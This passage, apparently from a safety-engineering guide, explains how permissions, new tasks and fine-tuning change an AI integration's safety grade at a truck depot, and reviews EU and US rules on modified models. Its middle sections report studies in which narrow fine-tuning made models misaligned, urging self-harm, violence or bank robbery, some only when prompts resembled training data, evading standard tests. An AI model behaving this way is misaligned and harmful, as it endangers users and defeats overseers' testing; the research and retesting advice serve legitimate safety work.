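The depot can also train the model further on its own records, connect it to more equipment or give it another job. The engineer can regrade the model before any of these changes takes effect if somebody tells her about it first.

### What each change affects

| Change | What it mainly affects | What the engineer must set again |
|---|---|---|
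| Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples | Behaviour | Usually neither input to the matrix, but she must repeat the tests that relied on the old behaviour |
| A new tool or permission | Control | The software control category |
| A weaker filter or fewer human checks | Control | The software control category |
| A new task | Severity | The severity category, and often the control category too |

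Schnurr similarly sorts technical and organisational changes into changes to the model, the system around it, its safeguards and the organisation that uses it.

Like a provider's update, fine-tuning usually leaves the SwCI unchanged, because the model's behaviour is not an input to the matrix. The engineer should still check the control category, since fine-tuning can weaken a safeguard. For example, if the depot trains two models on the same records and uses one to check the other, both may learn the same errors, which the check could then miss.

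A new task requires a new list of mishaps. Suppose the workshop model only suggests when to repaint the trucks, and the worst credible result is a skin rash that causes no lost workdays. The severity is negligible and the control category is 4, so the grade is SwCI 4. If the depot then asks the model to suggest when to replace brake hoses, the severity becomes catastrophic and the grade becomes SwCI 3, even if technicians are just as free to ignore the advice.

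### One permission that moves a role from SwCI 3 to SwCI 1

Suppose the trucks have electronic brake controllers, and the workshop model can read their settings. It suggests adjustments, which technicians may ignore because the approved manual already gives a safe value for each truck. A wrong setting could keep a truck from braking in time, so the severity is catastrophic. Combined with control category 4, this makes the role SwCI 3, or SwCI 2 under Nagy and Sivapragasam's stricter reading.

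The technicians get tired of typing in the values they accept, so a manager gives the model permission to write settings directly to the trucks. Nobody reviews a new setting before the truck's next trip, and no device would reject a dangerous one. The model now controls safety-significant hardware with no planned way to intervene, which puts it in category 1 and makes it SwCI 1, even if it sends the same values it used to suggest.

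The engineer now has to analyse the design and code too. The manager had other options:

| What the model may do with the brake settings | Control category | SwCI | Risk recorded if the required work is unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a change that technicians can ignore | 4 | 3 | Medium |
| Prepare a change that a technician must apply, with redundant, independent checks for each hazard | 3 | 2 | Serious |
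| Make a change that an independent device has time to detect and reverse | 2 | 1 | High |
| Make a change that nothing checks | 1 | 1 | High |

The second option would have saved most of the typing, because the model could fill in the form and leave the technician to press a button. But the technician has to read the form, and the depot has to add the independent checks.

Permissions can also change without any change to the AI system. If the depot's model inherited its user's permissions, as agents on GenAI.mil do, it could be in control category 4 for a clerk who can only read brake settings and in category 1 for a supervisor who can write them. The engineer would have to grade it for the account with the most permissions. An administrator who later gave the clerk write access for an unrelated reason would unknowingly change the model's control category for that clerk.

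### Narrow training with broad effects

The system's design shows how a permission affects control, but the effects of fine-tuning are harder to predict. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning even on harmless data could weaken a model's safety training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training on one narrow subject could make a model behave badly on unrelated ones, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Nature* published the study in January 2026.

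Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning, then asked it about other subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that its answers included telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and calling for the eradication of humans. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on a set of 48 questions chosen in advance.

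Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same kind of insecure code, but with requests that said it was for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself. Later results have weakened that conclusion. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, the versions trained without an educational explanation gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the versions trained with one did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

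Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the finding to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight sets caused broad misalignment, while correct answers to the same questions did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car-maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to catch by skimming a data set.

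*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports similar effects from training on medical, financial and sports data. On 168 questions outside those subjects, the three models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

### How much the rates depend on the model and the test

Domingues and colleagues made the broadest comparison, fine-tuning eight open-weight models on each of thirteen data sets and measuring eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and dangerous advice. They scored each change as the increase in bad behaviour divided by the largest increase possible. If a model misbehaved in 20% of answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the score would be (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

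Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. The two newest models had the lowest scores, but this may not mean that new models are safer to fine-tune. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their training method may have had less effect on Qwen3.8-27B because it left much of that model's unusual architecture unchanged. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability, since its results on ordinary tests fell by 6.7 percentage points.

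A single misalignment rate can also fail to reflect a change in behavior. On average across the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions but raised the discrimination score by 0.18. An engineer who ran only those questions would have missed the increase.

The measured rate of misalignment also depends on how answers are scored. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, in a *Position* paper on the standard of evidence in this field, scored the same answers with different AI judges and cut-off rules and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on unpopular tastes in art and music, which are odd but harmless, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Some of the effect in other studies may therefore come from the training data being unusual rather than malicious.

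Ordinary data appears much less dangerous. Wang and colleagues found that training on human-written text caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), models fine-tuned on aligned answers rarely gave misaligned answers.

### Models that pass the usual tests

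A fine-tuned model can behave well until a request resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

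The same pattern appeared with insecure code mixed into ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the instructions asked for answers in a code template like the one in the training data, the rate was 25%.

Repairs to a misaligned model are hard to verify. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples of good conversation, but their model still misbehaved when a request contained cues from the training that had misaligned it. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues did not use such cues in their main test. A team that relied on standard questions without those cues could therefore declare a model repaired too early.

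*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, so screening the data is not enough either.

### Rival explanations

Wang and colleagues think that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including malicious and sarcastic ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character that would give such advice, along with that character's other habits. They found a pattern of internal activity, which they call a "toxic persona", that separated their misaligned models from the others. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better.

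Nadaf's experiments support this. He found a comparable pattern in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking it throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. But blocking the pattern he found also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being taught, so this would be a poor safeguard for a depot that wants the training to work.

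Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, offer a reason why a model fine-tuned on bad advice in one subject tends to become misaligned in general. The model can learn to give bad advice in that subject only, but general misalignment fits the training data better and is more stable.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that fine-tuning changes a model's character. They measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. The closer the question, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Format mattered as well as subject, since rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average.

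The question is unsettled, but an engineer can test for both possibilities now. If misalignment comes from a general character, she should test subjects far from the training data. If it depends on distance from that data, she should concentrate on requests that resemble it, as the fishing-trip result also suggests. Measuring the distance itself, however, requires access to the model's internal activity.

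### Retesting the depot's fine-tuned model

The depot has a good reason to fine-tune, because its mechanics use local abbreviations that the provider never tested. Training on a few thousand old notes might teach the model to read these abbreviations. Most of the notes are presumably correct, so the studies give no reason to expect the fine-tuned model to recommend bank robbery.

Some notes may record bad practice, though, such as a shortcut that technicians took for years. Wang and colleagues found that misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but for code it appeared only when three quarters were wrong. Nobody has measured the figure for brake notes. In the same study, the toxic-persona pattern became more active with as little as 5% bad data, before behavioural tests detected any misalignment, so a provider that can inspect the model's internals might warn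 a customer early.

The studies tested models' answers to questions, so their misalignment rates don't estimate how often a fine-tuned model would miss a brake fault. They do show that testing a fine-tuned model only on the subject of its training is not enough. If all five of the depot's roles share the fine-tuned copy, the engineer has to retest every safety-related role, including the cab warning, which has nothing to do with mechanics' notes. Using the fine-tuned copy only for the notes and leaving the other roles on the original would require less retesting.

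She should write the new tests in the format the model will receive in deployment. Conditional misalignment would be most likely to appear with that format, because the depot's daily notes look just like the model's training data.

### The European test for a new model provider

In European law, someone who fine-tunes a model may become the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), this requires a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

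A company that neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute uses a substitute threshold. According to the law firm Freshfields, this is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The test applies only to downstream companies. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explains that later training by the original provider, however large, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

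The fine-tuning runs that caused emergent misalignment were far too small to meet this test. For the earlier example of a model with 100 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training text, fine-tuning once on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes 6 × 100 billion × 3 million, or 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. A third of the original training is about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about 1.9 million times as many. Even the lower substitute figure is about 18,500 times the size of the run.

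The test is therefore almost useless for detecting changes in behaviour. The European Commission designed it to decide who takes on a model provider's duties, and wanted most fine-tuning not to trigger them. According to the Commission's FAQ, a company that exceeds the threshold only has to document its changes and the new training data. Requiring the depot to write a copyright policy for its brake notes would not improve safety. But an integrator may wrongly assume that a modified model doesn't need retesting because it doesn't legally count as a new one.

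The US defence handbook's rule on modified commercial software sets no minimum size for a modification, so even a short fine-tuning run would probably trigger it. This rule is much more cautious, and perhaps too cautious for the newsletter.

### Substantial modification

The AI Act's second test applies to systems that are already high-risk and does not depend on computing power. A change to such a system is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose that was assessed. Once the high-risk duties apply, a substantially modified system will need a new assessment, and under Article 25 an outside company that made the change will be responsible for that assessment.

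A 6,000-example fine-tuning run could easily count, because the test is based on effects such as accuracy and bias. A new tool that lets the system act more independently could also count. Under the EU's general product guidance, which Schnurr uses as a model, the company does not have to redo tests and documents for the parts that the change does not affect.

Schnurr's examples show how much judgement it still takes to decide whether a modification is substantial. A retailer buys a tool that ranks outside applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Later it uses the tool to choose staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds analysis of applicants' videos. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the tool on the past year's applications, or lowers the score needed to reach the shortlist. Lowering the score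 involves no training or new code, but it could change who gets a job.

The word "foresee" gives providers some influence over the answer, because they can avoid later assessments by describing many future changes in the first one. Schnurr calls the breadth of that first assessment a strategic choice. A broad description is reasonable if the provider has tested the changes it covers. Small updates can also add up, so Schnurr suggests that regulators consider periodically checking whether a series of minor changes has become a major one.

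This test fits general-purpose assistants poorly because they usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare the changed system with. The depot's engineer has a better baseline if she recorded the role, tools, permissions and safeguards when she first graded each integration.

### When existing software joins a larger system

In paragraph 4.4.1a of the standard, the Department of Defense instructs engineers to re-evaluate control categories when older software joins a larger system, even if no one has changed that software. Both European tests can miss this kind of change. Engineers should examine the functional and physical connections for ways the older functions could contribute to a mishap in the larger system.

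Schnurr describes a hospital where this would help. One AI system estimates each patient's risk from surgery, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward after surgery. The first system's provider then updates it to be more accurate for elderly patients. The second may now receive scores outside the range its provider tested, and miss a patient who is getting worse. The two systems together have become less safe, even though neither has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

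The same thing could happen at the depot. Suppose an old scheduling program lists a truck as available once its record shows no open faults, and technicians have always closed the faults. If the depot connects the program to the workshop model and lets the model close faults, a wrong answer can put a truck with bad brakes on the road. The engineer has to reassess the scheduling program as well as the model, because the program now acts on the model's output and there may be no one checking the list.

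The paragraph uses "should" rather than "shall", and it applies only when software joins a larger system, so it would not cover fine-tuning or, on a literal reading, an update to one of the hospital's systems after they were connected. The standard's general duty to track changes in software, users and missions covers those cases, but only if the people who manage risk hear about them. The depot could make that more likely by setting its network to block write access for any account that runs an agent until the engineer has entered a new grade.
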